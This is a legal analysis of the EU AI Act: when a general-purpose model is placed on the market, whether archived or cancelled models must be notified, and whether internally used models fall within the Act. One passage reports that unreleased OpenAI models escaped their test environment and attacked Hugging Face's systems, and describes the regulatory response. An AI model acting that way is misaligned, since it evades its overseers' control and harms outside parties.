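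Blocking European internet addresses keeps out direct users, but a ban in the contract is needed to cover a Toronto company with customers in Spain. A few Europeans may still disguise their location to reach the service. It would be hard to argue that the developer supplied them with the model, but a developer that knowingly kept billing thousands of such customers would have a weaker case for saying it had not.

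If a developer uploads a model's weights to a public repository under a licence that prohibits use in the EU, it is uncertain whether the model has been placed on the Union market. The licence clearly excludes the EU, but anyone there can still download the file, and one of the Commission's examples of placement is an upload for direct download on the Union market. The exclusion rule in the Guidelines concerns companies that build the model into their own systems and does not expressly extend to public downloads. A developer would be safer if it also blocked downloads from the EU.

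### A launch that never happens

A company that announces a model, shows it on stage and then cancels the release has not made the model available, because it has not supplied it to anyone. Under the Blue Guide, displaying a product at a trade fair does not count as placing it on the market. An announcement alone, even one with a release date, almost certainly does not count either.

Taking orders is riskier because, under the Blue Guide, an offer can be enough to place a product on the market, even if the customer hasn't received it. Suppose the developer finishes the model, signs contracts giving European companies access from the first of the month, and then cancels the release the day before. If product law applied strictly, the developer might already have placed the model on the market, because it made an agreement about a finished product.

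The Guidelines' examples of supply all involve a model that people can obtain or use. The more natural reading is that an AI model is placed on the market when customers get access, not when they sign a contract, but no court has confirmed this. If the model was still in training when the customers signed, signing did not place it on the market, because the Blue Guide requires the manufacturing stage to be over.

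### Leaked and stolen weights

If someone steals a model's weights from a developer's servers, the developer has not offered the model to anyone or agreed to transfer it. The developer has therefore not supplied the model, even if thousands of people in the EU later download the stolen copy. This is the best reading of Article 3(10), although neither the Act nor the Guidelines mention theft.

If a European company builds a product on the stolen weights, that should not make the developer a provider, because the Guidelines' rules on downstream products are written for cases where the developer has made its model available to someone. The developer can lose this protection if it responds to the leak by licensing the stolen copies to European users or selling them support, because it then begins to supply the model itself.

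A developer may also have guarded its weights carelessly. In *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, Soares (2026) reports that the legal scholar Gianmarco Gori draws a comparison with the EU's Product Liability Directive, under which manufacturers can argue that a product left their control against their will. Gori asks whether an AI company need only say that it did not want this to happen, or whether regulators should examine what it did to prevent it. Poor security may breach other duties, but it is hard to see how carelessness alone could amount to supply. The comparison is of limited help because the Commission's Guidelines do not apply to liability law.

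The Act's exemption for research and testing may also cover models that escape by their own actions. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that unreleased models had left their test environment and attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. MLex reported that Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, has called for amending it if the exemption turns out to cover such cases.

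An attack of this kind does not place a model on the market under the ordinary meaning of supply, since the victim does not receive the model for distribution or use. The Commission nevertheless claims authority over such incidents. Its spokesman Thomas Regnier said it can enforce the law against a provider "starting from the testing phase" after a loss of control that affects the EU's internal market, according to The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?*. His reference to a "provider" leaves open how a company with no model on the market would come within the rule. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reports that the EU is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic, so the Commission may soon have to explain its position in more detail.

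### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026, the American company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model exceptionally good at finding weaknesses in software, and decided not to release it to the public. It gave selected organisations access through a programme called Project Glasswing so they could find and repair vulnerabilities before attackers exploited them. According to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus*, the participants were 12 American technology companies, including Apple, Microsoft and Amazon, and 40 other organisations that Anthropic did not name.

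Most of the definition clearly applies. Anthropic supplied the model to outsiders, who used it for their own work, and it was acting in a business context when it shared its newest product with other large companies. It is less clear whether Anthropic supplied the model "on the Union market". If even one of the 40 unnamed organisations had access in the EU, Anthropic probably placed the model on the market. Use by the American companies' European offices might also count.

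The Commission's early statements suggest that there was no such access. It described Anthropic's cybersecurity models as not yet available in the EU (RTÉ, *Anthropic talks to EU, including on its cyber security models, Commission says*). Laura Caroli, who helped draft the Act, also assumed that Anthropic had not released the model on the market. According to The Decoder's summary of her remarks to Politico, she said that this was why the EU had been sidelined and that a release would have brought binding obligations.

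In *Mythos, Project Glasswing and regulating catastrophic risk caused by AI models*, the law firm CMS leaves open whether the Act could apply if someone used a model blocked in the EU to hack software there. CMS raises the question because the Act covers some cases in which people use a system's output in the Union. But that provision concerns AI systems, and it does not make a model's output count as a supply of the model.

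CMS also suggests that Anthropic could rely on the exemption for research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, but CMS thinks Project Glasswing probably does not count as such testing. But the exemption ends when a company places the model on the market, so Anthropic would first have to show that giving the model to its partners was not placement. Partners that used the model to repair their own products were doing more than testing.

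A restricted release does not show whether a model has been placed on the market, because a developer can restrict access for safety reasons in either case. Mondaq's *New era of compliance in the EU* presents staged access for vetted users as the kind of risk mitigation that the Code's signatories are supposed to apply.

In public, the Commission avoided the question of placement. It told RTÉ that Anthropic, as a signatory of the Code, had to address risks from a service that "may or may not be offered in Europe". In May, Regnier said access as such was not the issue and EU legislation allowed a response to these risks, according to the Azerbaijani news agency Report's *ЕК усиливает давление на Anthropic из-за отсутствия доступа к ИИ Mythos* (2026). He also promised that the Commission would obtain access to Mythos "if needed" once its enforcement powers began in August, according to IAPP's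 *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*.

Euronews (2026) reported in June that Anthropic had to cut off all non-American users, including Europeans, from Mythos 5, a later model in the series, and from Fable 5 because of security concerns in the United States. By September, ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, was testing Mythos 5 but had no access to the newer Mythos 5.1, as Business Standard's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026) reports.

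ENISA's tests probably do not count as placing the model on the market, for the same reason as tests by any other public body. Commercial access for a European company would be different. If that company used a later Mythos model from the same pre-training run as the preview, on the Commission's reading Anthropic would have placed the preview on the market too from then on.

The Commission did not say in any of these statements whether it regards Mythos Preview as placed on the Union market, and Anthropic declined to comment on ENISA's access in September. If Anthropic kept all access outside the EU, it most likely did not place the preview on the market. To confirm that, the Commission would need to know who the 40 unnamed organisations were, where their staff used the model and what Anthropic's contracts allowed them to build with it.

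## Whether the duty covers a model that is never marketed

In this version of the earlier example, the developer finishes the training run of 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP, tests the model on its own machines for three weeks, and then stores the weights without using them again. No customer receives the model, and employees use it only for the tests. The developer has clearly not placed the model on the market, but it is much less clear whether it ever had to notify the Commission.

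Lawyers could defend three answers, to which this report gives its own names. The *release reading* requires notice only from developers that place their model on the Union market. The *training reading* requires it from everyone who trains a general-purpose model past the threshold, whatever they plan to do with it. Under the *intention reading*, the duty applies to a developer for as long as it plans to market the model.

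### The case against a duty

Under Article 2(1)(a), the Act applies to providers "placing on the market general-purpose AI models in the Union". A company that archives its model does not place it on the market, so on this argument neither Article 52 nor the rest of Chapter V applies to the company. *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act*, a guide from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, states more generally that the Act regulates only models on the EU market.

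However, Article 2(1)(a) identifies which companies the Act governs, not when each duty begins. A company that already sells other models in the EU is within the Act before its next training run starts, so a supporter of the training reading could argue that it owes notice of every large model it trains. The European Commission's Guidelines slightly support this argument. They require a public training summary for "all the provider's models placed on the market", which suggests that a provider might have models it has not placed on the market. But Article 52(1) places the duty on "the relevant provider", which most naturally means the provider of the model in question, and selling one model does not make a company the provider of another that it keeps in storage.

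The definition of "provider" is a bigger obstacle. Under Article 3(3), a provider develops a model, or has it developed, and "places it on the market", so a developer who archives a model without releasing it meets only the first condition. In every example the European Commission gives of a provider, somebody releases the model.

Yet the Act also uses "provider" for companies that have released nothing. Article 54 requires a provider outside the EU to appoint its representative *before* placing a model on the market. If a company became a provider only by placing a model on the market, this duty would arise too late for any newcomer to comply. "Provider" must therefore sometimes include a company that is preparing to release a model. This gives a regulator a good argument when dealing with a developer that has a launch date. It gives little support to the training reading, because a developer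 that has archived a model is not preparing to release it.

A third argument is that the archived model is not a general-purpose AI model. Article 3(63) excludes models "used for research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market", and this model was used only for testing. If the exception applies, Article 52 does not apply to the model, however much compute the developer used to train it.

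If read that broadly, the exception would exclude every unreleased model from the definition of a general-purpose model, even a highly capable one about to launch, because every model is in development until its release. Recital 97, quoted in gdpr.blog.hu's *Deep dive into the AI Act part 7* (2024), limits the exception to models used before placement on the market for the "sole purpose" of research, development and prototyping. The recital adds that the developer must still comply if it later places the model on the market.

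The word "sole" supports applying the duty to a developer that is preparing a product for sale. It gives much weaker support for applying it to one that archived its model, since testing was the model's sole use. The word "before" could be read literally to require an eventual placement on the market, so that the exception would not cover a model that stays in storage for good. But that reading would exempt models that developers go on to sell and apply the duty to those they never sell, which nobody can have wanted.

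The Commission has not explained how far the exception goes. Its Guidelines quote the exception in full, then move straight on to generality and compute. Its older answers quote the definition but leave the exception out.

Article 2(8) provides the most direct of the five arguments. It excludes from the Act "any research, testing or development activity" on models before they are placed on the market, and training a model is clearly development. This holds even if the developer intended to sell the model. Pistillo (2026) explains in *Internal deployment in the AI Act*, a chapter of legal commentary, that recital 25 applies the exclusion to product-oriented research as well as to pure science.

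The exclusion does not cover "testing in real world conditions", according to the last sentence of Article 2(8) in the copy of the Act hosted by Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory. The developer tested the archived model on its own machines, so this limit does not affect it. If the developer had let a thousand volunteers in Lyon use the model for their daily errands, the exclusion would not cover that testing. Even then, the duty to notify depends on training compute, and the limit would not bring the earlier training back within the Act or make the developer a provider.

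Article 2(8) also requires pre-market work to follow "applicable Union law". If that phrase included Article 52, so that the article applied despite the exclusion, it would include every other article of the Act too, and the exclusion would have no effect.

A better reply is that EU courts generally apply a specific rule over a general one of equal rank. Article 52(1) specifically requires notice at a time that nearly always falls during development, and Article 55(1)(b) specifically covers risks that stem from development. The European Commission reasons this way in its older answers, where it cites Article 2(8) "as a general matter" and then lists notification among the duties that apply before release.

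It is uncertain how much development the exclusion covers. Pistillo divides the work before deployment into three stages (experiments and planning, pre-training, and post-training) and concludes that the exclusion could cover all of them or only some. He also cites a 2024 commentary by Van Eecke and Regenhardt, who found it difficult to tell when research and development comes within the Act.

The last argument rests on recital 97, under which the obligations of model providers should apply "once" their models are on the market. If "once" sets a start date, it is not quite accurate, because Article 54 imposes a duty that a provider must perform before then. "Once" could also be a condition that limits the obligations to models that reach the market. Under either reading, a word in a recital cannot override the timetable in Article 52(1).

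A strict reading of Article 2(8) and the word "once" is too broad, because it would exempt every developer until release, including those that Article 52(1) clearly addresses during training. The definition of "provider" and the exception for research models are harder arguments to answer, because both can be set aside for a model intended for the market and still apply in full to one that is not.

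Pistillo reaches a similar result for models generally. He is more persuaded by the argument that a general-purpose model comes within the Act when its developer builds it into a system and puts that system into service, even if only employees use it. On that argument, a model that nobody has built into such a system stays outside the Act until it is released. Pistillo is writing about internal deployment, not notification, but an archived model fits his description of a model outside the Act.

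### The case for a duty

The best argument for a duty comes from the words "will be met" in Article 52(1), which base a trigger on advance knowledge. In the 66-day run, total compute passes the threshold on day 18, and a launch might follow on day 120, after testing. If the duty began only at launch, the developer would almost always have crossed the threshold already, so the advance-knowledge trigger would rarely apply.

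Even if the duty covered only marketed models, the requirement to notify once a provider knows that its model will cross the threshold would still apply in some cases. For example, a developer could release a model trained with 9 × 10^24 FLOP and then decide to train it with another 3 × 10^24. The developer would already be a provider, and it would know that the model was going to cross the threshold of 10^25. But recital 112 shows that the legislators were thinking of the ordinary large run, whose size a developer plans before training.

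The release reading also does not fit the deadline in Article 52(1), which is two weeks from the day the requirement is met or the developer knows it will be. For a model launched on day 120, that period ended months before the developer became a provider. Either the developer is in breach at launch, even though it had no earlier duty to notify, or the two weeks start at launch, which the article does not provide for. The Court of Justice prefers interpretations that give a provision practical effect, so it would probably reject the release reading.

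All of this concerns models that eventually reach customers. It shows that the duty can arise before release, but the duty may still depend on a release being planned.

Recital 112 has the same limit. According to the recital, as reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, early notice helps the AI Office "anticipate the placing on the market" of these models. Notice of a model that its developer never meant to release would not serve that purpose.

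Supporters of the training reading can also point to recitals 114 and 115, which require risk management and, where appropriate, cybersecurity along a model's entire lifecycle. The European Commission takes that lifecycle to include pre-training. It also says that a systemic-risk provider's duties begin once the model meets the condition for classification, without waiting for release, so on its view a provider can owe substantive duties while it is still training the model.

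These passages establish how long a provider's duties last, but not who is a provider. They also concern the safety duties in Article 55, so they bear on notification only indirectly.

Two other provisions support the training reading more than commentators tend to notice. Article 51 classifies a model by its capabilities, without reference to the market. The last sentence of Article 52(1), as set out in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 52 Procedure*, allows the Commission to designate a model that presents systemic risks but has not been notified. It has no market condition either. A supporter could add that an archived model still poses a real danger, because someone may steal its weights or its developer may later decide to sell it.

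However, both provisions apply only to a "general-purpose AI model", and the definition of that term excludes research models. The definition of systemic risk in Article 3(65) also refers partly to the market. As the European Commission quotes it, the risk must have "a significant impact on the Union market" and be capable of spreading "at scale across the value chain". An archived model has no value chain, although someone who stole the model could create one. The legislators did not clearly require notice of such models, though they may have had good reason to want it.

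The European Commission describes the duty in two ways on its answers page. It refers to notice "when developing" a systemic-risk model only in a summary of how such models differ from open-source models with lighter duties, where the developer's plans to sell did not matter. It refers to models "to be placed on the EU market" when explaining what companies had to do from August 2025. The second phrase is more careful and deserves more weight.

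### A duty that depends on the plan to market

Under the intention reading, the duty to notify begins before release and exists for the sake of the market. A developer is therefore bound once it can foresee that a model it plans to market in the EU will cross the threshold, and has no duty to notify if it has no such plan.

The European Commission came closest to stating this in its older answers. It wrote that certain duties concern the development phase of models "intended for, but prior to, the placing on the market", and gave notification as its first example. LexisNexis' *EU AI Act* (2025) summarises that answer but omits the words about intention, which makes the answer look like support for the training reading.

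The European Commission's Guidelines similarly assume that a provider wants to market its model. They say the AI Office encourages informal cooperation with providers during training, to help them comply and "ensure timely market placement". The Commission therefore calls a company a provider while its model is still in training.

This reading also departs least from the provisions that seem to conflict. The exclusion in Article 2(8) cannot cover every model before release, or a developer could never owe notice during training. It has to be set aside only for models the developer intends to market, because the legislators wanted early notice of those. It can apply as written to all other models. The exception in Article 3(63) works in much the same way if "sole purpose" in recital 97 refers to the developer's aim. It would then cover a model trained only for study but not one trained for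 a product, which has a commercial purpose beyond research.

The objection to the intention reading is that it changes "places" in Article 3(3) to "places or plans to place". EU law permits a penalty only on a clear and unambiguous legal basis. A company facing a fine could fairly say that it had placed nothing on the market and so concluded from the definition that it was not a provider. It could also argue that preparing a product for sale is itself "development", so the research exception still applies despite the word "sole".

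Article 54 best answers the first point, because it uses "provider" for a company that has yet to release its model. Accepting the second point would leave almost no case in which a developer had to notify during training, and the legislators are unlikely to have written recital 112 for so few models. The intention reading is therefore the most likely of the three to succeed, although a court that cared more about the wording of definitions than about the purpose of Article 52 could choose the release reading.

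The Commission could have reduced this doubt by clarifying development-phase duties, as it had promised. Lawyers at Orrick complain that the Guidelines contain "no significant explanation". This is a little harsh, since the Commission did settle its own view of when notice is due, but it is fair on the question of who counts as a provider before release. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) also leaves that question open.

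### Models in training on 2 August 2025

Section 5.3 of the Guidelines is the closest thing to a test of these readings. It set the August 2025 deadline for models already trained, in training or planned, and the European Commission addressed it to providers working on such a model "with a view to placing the model on the market" after 2 August.

The release reading does not fit this passage. The Commission calls these companies providers and applies Article 52(1) to them, although their models were by definition not yet on the market and some did not even exist. Guidelines cannot create a duty that the Act lacks, but a company that follows the release reading should expect the Commission to disagree.

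The passage also describes only companies that plan to market a model. A company that finished a model in spring 2025 and scheduled its release for October had to give notice. A company that finished one at the same time but decided against release and archived it in June is outside the group that the Commission describes. If the Commission had wanted notice of every large unreleased model, it could have left out the words about placing it on the market.

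The phrase "with a view to placing" might instead serve only to separate later models from those already on the market before 2 August 2025, which have until 2027 to comply. The Commission needed some way to make that distinction and may not have been thinking of archived models. However, the same phrase appears in the paragraph that invites companies to tell the AI Office about difficulties in complying. There the Commission also promises special consideration for newcomers to the systemic-risk tier, to allow "a timely placing on the market". In both places, the Commission is concerned with companies that want to sell.

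Section 5.3 is a transitional passage and does not address models that a company trained with no plan to sell. The main passage on notification tells "providers" to estimate their compute and does not mention intention. Section 5.3 is therefore good evidence against the release reading and fair evidence for the intention reading, but it is not enough on its own to settle the case of an archived model.

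### What would show an intention to market

If the duty depends on whether the provider planned to market the model, the useful evidence is records from the two weeks in which notice would have been due, or from before. The fact that the model was never released is poor evidence, because the provider may have planned a launch and then cancelled it.

A commercial launch would usually involve many preparations. A developer that expects to sell a model will have revenue forecasts, a product schedule and computing power reserved for serving customers, separate from what it needs for training. It may have given prospective buyers a date. Some preparations point to the EU in particular, such as a draft of the public training summary or a search for an authorised representative. A research project leaves different evidence, perhaps a proposal with a scientific question and a budget that ends with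 the experiment.

Training cost is also evidence that a developer plans to market a model, though weaker. The European Commission cites an estimate by the research organisation Epoch AI that a training run at the threshold costs tens of millions of euros. Few companies spend that much without expecting some benefit. But the benefit need not come from customers, since a developer can use a model internally, for instance to help build the next one.

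The company's past conduct may be stronger evidence of whether it intended to market the model. If it has trained eight models past the threshold and sold seven, an undocumented claim that the eighth was purely for research would be hard to accept. Since the Commission can impose fines, it would normally have to prove its case, but it could do so with past conduct and ordinary business records, without a signed launch plan.

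Developers usually plan to release a model only if testing shows that it is safe enough and better than the one already on sale. Such a conditional plan should count as an intention to market the model. Otherwise, a company could escape the duty by postponing its formal decision until the end of testing, and careful companies, which do decide late, would have a lighter duty than careless ones. But a company should not count as intending to market a model if it trains the model to see whether a new design works and has only a vague idea that someone might one day find a use for it.

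The Commission's foreseeability test for compute would also suit release. The duty would then depend on whether a well-informed person inside the company, looking at its papers in the relevant two weeks, would have thought an EU launch reasonably likely. One advantage is that nobody would need to establish what the chief executive privately hoped. The Commission has not adopted such a test, and a company could object that it departs even further from the word "places".

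On the intention reading, the duty applies only if the developer's plan also concerns the Union market, so a developer that intends to sell only in the United States and Japan owes no notice. It would be wise to record that decision early. The European Commission already expects developers that supply other companies to exclude the Union market clearly, and it will probably expect at least as much from a developer that explains years later why it did not notify.

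The Commission treats all versions from one pre-training run as the same model, so a plan to sell any of them is enough. Developers often do not want to sell the raw pre-trained model, but a developer that plans to fine-tune it into a chatbot for European customers has the necessary intention from the start.

Conversely, a developer might train a model purely for research, archive it without notifying the Commission, and decide fourteen months later to sell it in the EU. Its notice would be more than a year late on the training reading, but on the intention reading it had no duty until it decided to sell, and it makes sense to give it two weeks from then. That deadline does not quite fit the text of Article 52(1), because the model met the compute requirement long before. But the requirement could only apply to this developer once it became a provider in the wider sense that Article 54 implies,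 and it would be harsh to punish it for missing a deadline that did not bind it at the time.

### Cancelling after the deadline has passed

The difficult case for a company is when it plans to release a model, fails to give notice, and later cancels the release. In the run of 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP, notice is due on day 4. The developer intends to sell the model but doesn't send the notice. Training ends on day 66 and testing on day 87. On day 90, the board cancels the launch and has the weights archived.

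On the intention reading, the cancellation does not undo the breach. On day 4 the developer already planned to market the model and knew how large it would be, so the conditions for the duty were met. Nothing in Article 52 excuses a missed deadline because of later events. If it did, a company could wait to see how its models turned out and notify the Commission only about the ones it liked. The AI Office would then hear mainly about models whose developers no longer had any doubts, but it wants early notice so that it can prepare before that point.

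The company's best defence is to reject the intention reading. Under the literal words of Article 3(3), it never became the model's provider because it never placed the model on the market, so it cannot have breached a provider's duty. This argument is respectable, but it has the same weakness as the defence of the aborted run. Nobody could have known on day 4 whether the company had a duty, because that would depend on a board meeting twelve weeks later.

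A developer that cancels the launch before the deadline owes no notice on either the release or the intention reading, provided that the duty lapses once release is no longer forecast or planned, which is the more sensible view. On the training reading, cancelling the launch makes no difference as long as the training goes ahead.

It is less clear whether the developer that cancelled on day 90 must still send its overdue notice. The AI Office no longer has a launch to prepare for, and the developer has dropped the plan that created the duty. But the model has now definitely passed the threshold, and a company does not usually escape an overdue obligation by waiting until meeting it would serve no purpose. The cautious course would be to send the notice late and explain in it that the company has cancelled the release.

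### The readings applied

A developer that never planned to market its model probably does not have to give notice. We can be fairly confident of this because the release and intention readings both lead to it, and the training reading has the least support in the definitions. The answer is less certain if the developer planned a release and then cancelled it. The release and intention readings then lead to different results, and the Commission's published statements support the intention reading, which leaves the company in breach.

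In every case in the table, the model's training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP, and the developer could foresee this before training. In the first column of facts, the developer later releases the model in the EU.

| Reading | Release planned throughout | Release planned, then cancelled | Release never planned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release reading | Notice due, but only once the developer places the model on the market | No notice due, and no deadline missed | No notice due |
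| Intention reading | Notice due within two weeks of foreseeing the threshold | Notice due if the plan still stood at the deadline; cancelling later does not cure a missed one | No notice due unless the developer later decides to market the model |
| Training reading | Notice due within two weeks of foreseeing the threshold | Notice due, whatever the date of the cancellation | Notice due within two weeks of foreseeing the threshold |

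## Models used only inside the company that built them

AI companies usually use a new model internally before they sell it, and some models are only ever used internally. Pistillo notes that OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for six months before its public release. He also cites an estimate by METR, an organisation that tests advanced models, that the best internal models are on average about two months ahead of the best public ones.

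The developer of the 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP model might give it only to its own engineers, for writing software. If that counts as placing the model on the market, the company is its provider and has all the duties of a provider of a systemic-risk model. On the intention reading, planning to use the model in-house would then count as planning to place it on the market, so notice would be due on day 4 of training, as for a model meant for sale.

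The AI Act does not expressly require large developers to manage catastrophic risk from internal use of their frontier models, as California's Senate Bill 53 does. Apollo Research's *Internal Deployment of AI Models and Systems in the EU AI Act* (2025) calls the Act's application to internal models "an open question". Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, warns companies not to assume that a model is outside the Act because it stays in-house.

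### Recital 97 in three steps

The legislators came closest to addressing internal use in recital 97. Under the recital, when a company builds its own model into its own AI system and markets that system or puts it into service, the model also counts as placed on the market, and the duties for models apply in addition to those for systems. "Putting into service" includes a company's own use of a system in the Union, so using an in-house coding assistant there may be enough for the underlying model to count as placed on the market.

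The duties for general-purpose AI models do not apply if a company uses its own model only for internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for third parties and do not affect people's rights. This exception would cover a model that only summarises the minutes of staff meetings, but not one that ranks job applicants, because the ranking affects the applicants' rights.

The word "essential" describes the process in which the model is used. A software company cannot sell programs without writing them, so programming is essential to its product even if its engineers could do it without the model. The company might object that this reading makes almost everything it does essential. The Commission has not explained how to tell essential processes from others.

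The last step removes most of this difficulty for the largest models, because under the recital systemic-risk models are "always" subject to the relevant obligations. The exception for internal processes is worded just as absolutely, since it applies "in any case", so the two sentences conflict. The most sensible reading is that the exception does not cover systemic-risk models. It would still cover every general-purpose model below that tier, whereas extending it to systemic-risk models would leave "always" with no effect where it matters most.

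However, the word "always" in the recital only removes an exception. It does not mean that an in-house model has been placed on the market, and a recital could not extend the Act to companies that Article 2(1)(a) leaves out. The word "relevant" also limits the sentence. The duty to inform companies that build systems on a provider's model is irrelevant to an in-house model, because there are no such companies. But the duties to assess risks and protect the weights against theft make as much sense for an in-house model as for one on sale.

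### How the Commission restates the exception

According to the European Commission's older answers, which predate the final Code, a model built into its provider's own system counts as placed on the market unless the internal use is inessential, people's rights are unaffected and the model does not carry systemic risk. A model trained with 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP fails the third condition even if the company's staff only use it to summarise minutes.

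The Commission's answers also treat a model in qualifying internal use as not placed on the market at all, whereas under the recital the duties simply do not apply to it. The difference could matter for a smaller model that a company used in-house from June 2025 and first sold in 2026. Under the recital, the model was arguably on the market before 2 August 2025, so the company has until August 2027 to comply. Under the answers, the model reached the market in 2026 and the company had to comply at once.

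The last of the nine examples in the European Commission's 2025 Guidelines treats a model as placed on the market if its internal use is essential to a product or service for third parties, or affects the rights of people in the Union. The "or" follows from the recital, whose exception applies only if neither is the case. But the example doesn't mention systemic risk, so read alone, it would support an exception for a systemic-risk model used only for internal tasks such as writing minutes.

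That company should not rely on the omission. The nine items are examples, and the next part of the Guidelines repeats recital 97's rule on models built into a provider's own system as a further case of market placement, without mentioning an exception. The Guidelines are therefore compatible with the older answers, although repeating the third condition would have made things much easier for companies.

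### The route through an internal system

Pistillo's chapter, revised in May 2026, develops an analysis he began at Apollo Research. He starts with the main objection, that Article 2(1)(a) mentions putting into service only for AI systems. He offers two replies and finds the one based on recital 97 more persuasive.

One argument for treating internal use as placing a model on the market starts with what staff need to work with the model. The weights alone are of little use to them, so the company has to add a way to enter instructions and read the results, and usually access to files, software tools and computing power. With those parts added, the model belongs to an AI system as Article 3(1) defines it. If the company then supplies the system for its own use in the Union, it puts the system into service and, under recital 97, places the model on the market.

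Pistillo gives the example of AlphaEvolve, a coding agent that Google DeepMind built on its Gemini models. Google used it to make its data centres, chip design and AI training more efficient, including the training of the models inside AlphaEvolve. The European Commission similarly writes in its answers to frequently asked questions that agents in general typically contain a general-purpose model and are AI systems, because they usually have some form of interface.

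Pistillo expects few internal models to fall outside the Act on this argument, because a company that wants a model to do real work will nearly always give it tools.

Pistillo adds that it would be odd to exclude internal general-purpose models from the Act along with the systems built on them. The Act would then cover in-house systems with narrower and usually less dangerous models but not those with the most capable ones. However, a system can remain within the Act even if its model does not, so this gap appears only if excluding the model also excludes the system. He also concedes in a footnote that the result may fit a law whose duties for models are in some ways a lighter version of those for systems.

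This route's weak point is that it depends on a recital, recital 97. Articles 3(9) and 3(10) define placing on the market in terms of supply on the Union market, and neither mentions building a model into a system. Pistillo sets aside recital 109 elsewhere in the chapter because it departs from an article, and a company could use the same reasoning against recital 97.

Article 2(6), the exception for science discussed below, contradicts recital 109 fairly directly, but no article contradicts recital 97 as plainly. The Act does not define "supply", and Article 3(11) uses the word for a company's own use, so a court could rely on recital 97 to interpret the term. However, the legislators left "putting into service" out of the scope clause for models, which weighs against this reading. Pistillo speculates that they may have thought including it was unnecessary.

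In its 2025 memorandum, Apollo Research wrote that the argument for excluding internal models "does not seem persuasive". In the revised chapter, Pistillo concludes more cautiously that such models "could still fall" within the Act. The caution is right because no court has tested the argument that the Act covers a model through its use in an internal system. That argument is more likely than not to hold, especially since the Commission has adopted the recital's rule in its Guidelines.

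### A wider reading of "placing on the market"

Pistillo's other argument does not depend on the model being part of an AI system. He asks whether a company already places a model on the market when it makes the model available for use in its own business. The Blue Guide describes commercial activity broadly, and the EU regulation on products linked to deforestation treats use in a trader's own business as commercial. If the same applied to AI models, most work that employees do with an internal model would count as commercial.

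Pistillo has doubts about this reading himself. Few people would describe giving a tool to one's own staff as placing it on the market. The reading would also leave almost no difference between placing on the market and putting into service, except that putting into service would also cover use outside business. The legislators wrote "use *in* the Union" in one definition and "use *on* the Union market" in the other, which suggests they meant different things. He accepts that these problems may keep the reading from being adopted.

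The Blue Guide raises a further problem because it requires a supply to involve at least two persons, and a company and its engineers are one business. Under Article 3(11) of the AI Act, a company can "supply" a system to itself, but that provision includes the words "for own use", which Article 3(10) lacks. Pistillo cannot easily disregard the two-person requirement, because he relies on the Blue Guide for the meaning of commercial activity.

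Pistillo cites the Guidelines in support, quoting them as listing a general-purpose model "used for internal processes" among the examples of market placement. He leaves out the rest of the item, which limits it to processes that are essential or that affect people's rights. The item does confirm his point that a company can place a model on the market without giving it to anyone outside. But the Commission would not have needed those limits if all business use counted, so the item is evidence against the wider reading. Pistillo quotes the recital's similar limits in a footnote but does not consider them here.

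### Own use in the Union

If the wider reading fails, internal use matters mainly where the company has put a system into service. Under Article 3(11), a company does this when it supplies the system for its intended purpose, either to a deployer for first use or "for own use in the Union". The intended-purpose condition is usually met, because a company that builds a system for its staff intends them to use it in their work.

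Location is harder to settle because a system's users, its servers and the people who use its results may be in three different countries. Pistillo writes that the meaning of "in the Union" remains unclear, but his example is a company that gives access to staff in its EU offices. The Blue Guide similarly refers to the first use by an end user within the Union. The users' location is therefore the most natural test. The table applies this test to an American company's in-house coding agent.

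| Who uses the agent | Where it runs | Own use in the Union? |
|---|---|---|
| Engineers in Dublin | Texas | Yes, almost certainly |
| Engineers in San Francisco | Frankfurt | Uncertain: the company operates the agent in the EU, but nobody there uses it |
| Engineers in San Francisco, who send its code to colleagues in Dublin | Texas | Probably not: only the results reach the EU |
| One American engineer working from Lisbon for two weeks | Texas | Yes on the wording, although a regulator might not think it worth pursuing |

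This test works less well for long-running agents. An engineer in San Francisco might give an agent one instruction on Monday and leave it to work on servers in Frankfurt until Friday. Almost all of the agent's work would happen in the EU, but its only user would be in California. Neither the Act nor the Guidelines covers this case.

Under Article 2(1)(c), the Act also covers foreign providers and deployers of AI systems if the output is used in the EU. Pistillo thinks this output could include research results that an internal system produces abroad and the company shares with its European staff. Article 2(1)(b) covers deployers located in the EU, who might include those staff if they use the system themselves. However, both provisions concern AI systems rather than models. Using a system's output in the EU does not put the system into service there, so it does not place the underlying model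 on the market or require its developer to notify the Commission.

Many European offices are separate companies. If an American parent gives its Irish subsidiary access to the agent, it supplies the agent to another legal person. The subsidiary is then a deployer, and we can conclude that the parent has put the system into service without relying on the words "for own use". This supply also meets the Blue Guide's requirement of two persons, which makes the wider reading of market placement somewhat more plausible for corporate groups.

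### The exception for scientific research

A model in use in the Union may still be exempt under Article 2(6), which excludes AI systems and models, including their output, developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. This exclusion is for models used as research tools, unlike Article 2(8), which concerns work on a model before it goes into use.

The exception applies only if the developer made the model "specifically" for science and science is its "sole purpose" once it is in use. Pistillo concludes that a model does not qualify if its developer trained it for general use, even if a researcher later uses it only for experiments. Recital 109 supports the opposite conclusion, because it would spare people who develop *or* use models for scientific research, but Pistillo rejects the recital as incompatible with the article.

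He leaves open what happens when a company builds a system solely for science around a model that it trained for general use. Since Article 2(6) refers to systems "or" models, the system might be exempt while the model is not. The company would then owe duties for the model because of a system to which the Act does not apply. It could argue that an exempt system cannot be the reason for treating the model as marketed, and that argument seems sound.

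Recital 25 distinguishes scientific research from "product-oriented" research, which is exempt from the Act only until the company markets the system or model or puts it into service. Any other system used for research remains subject to the Act, so a company cannot exempt an ordinary internal model by assigning it to the research department.

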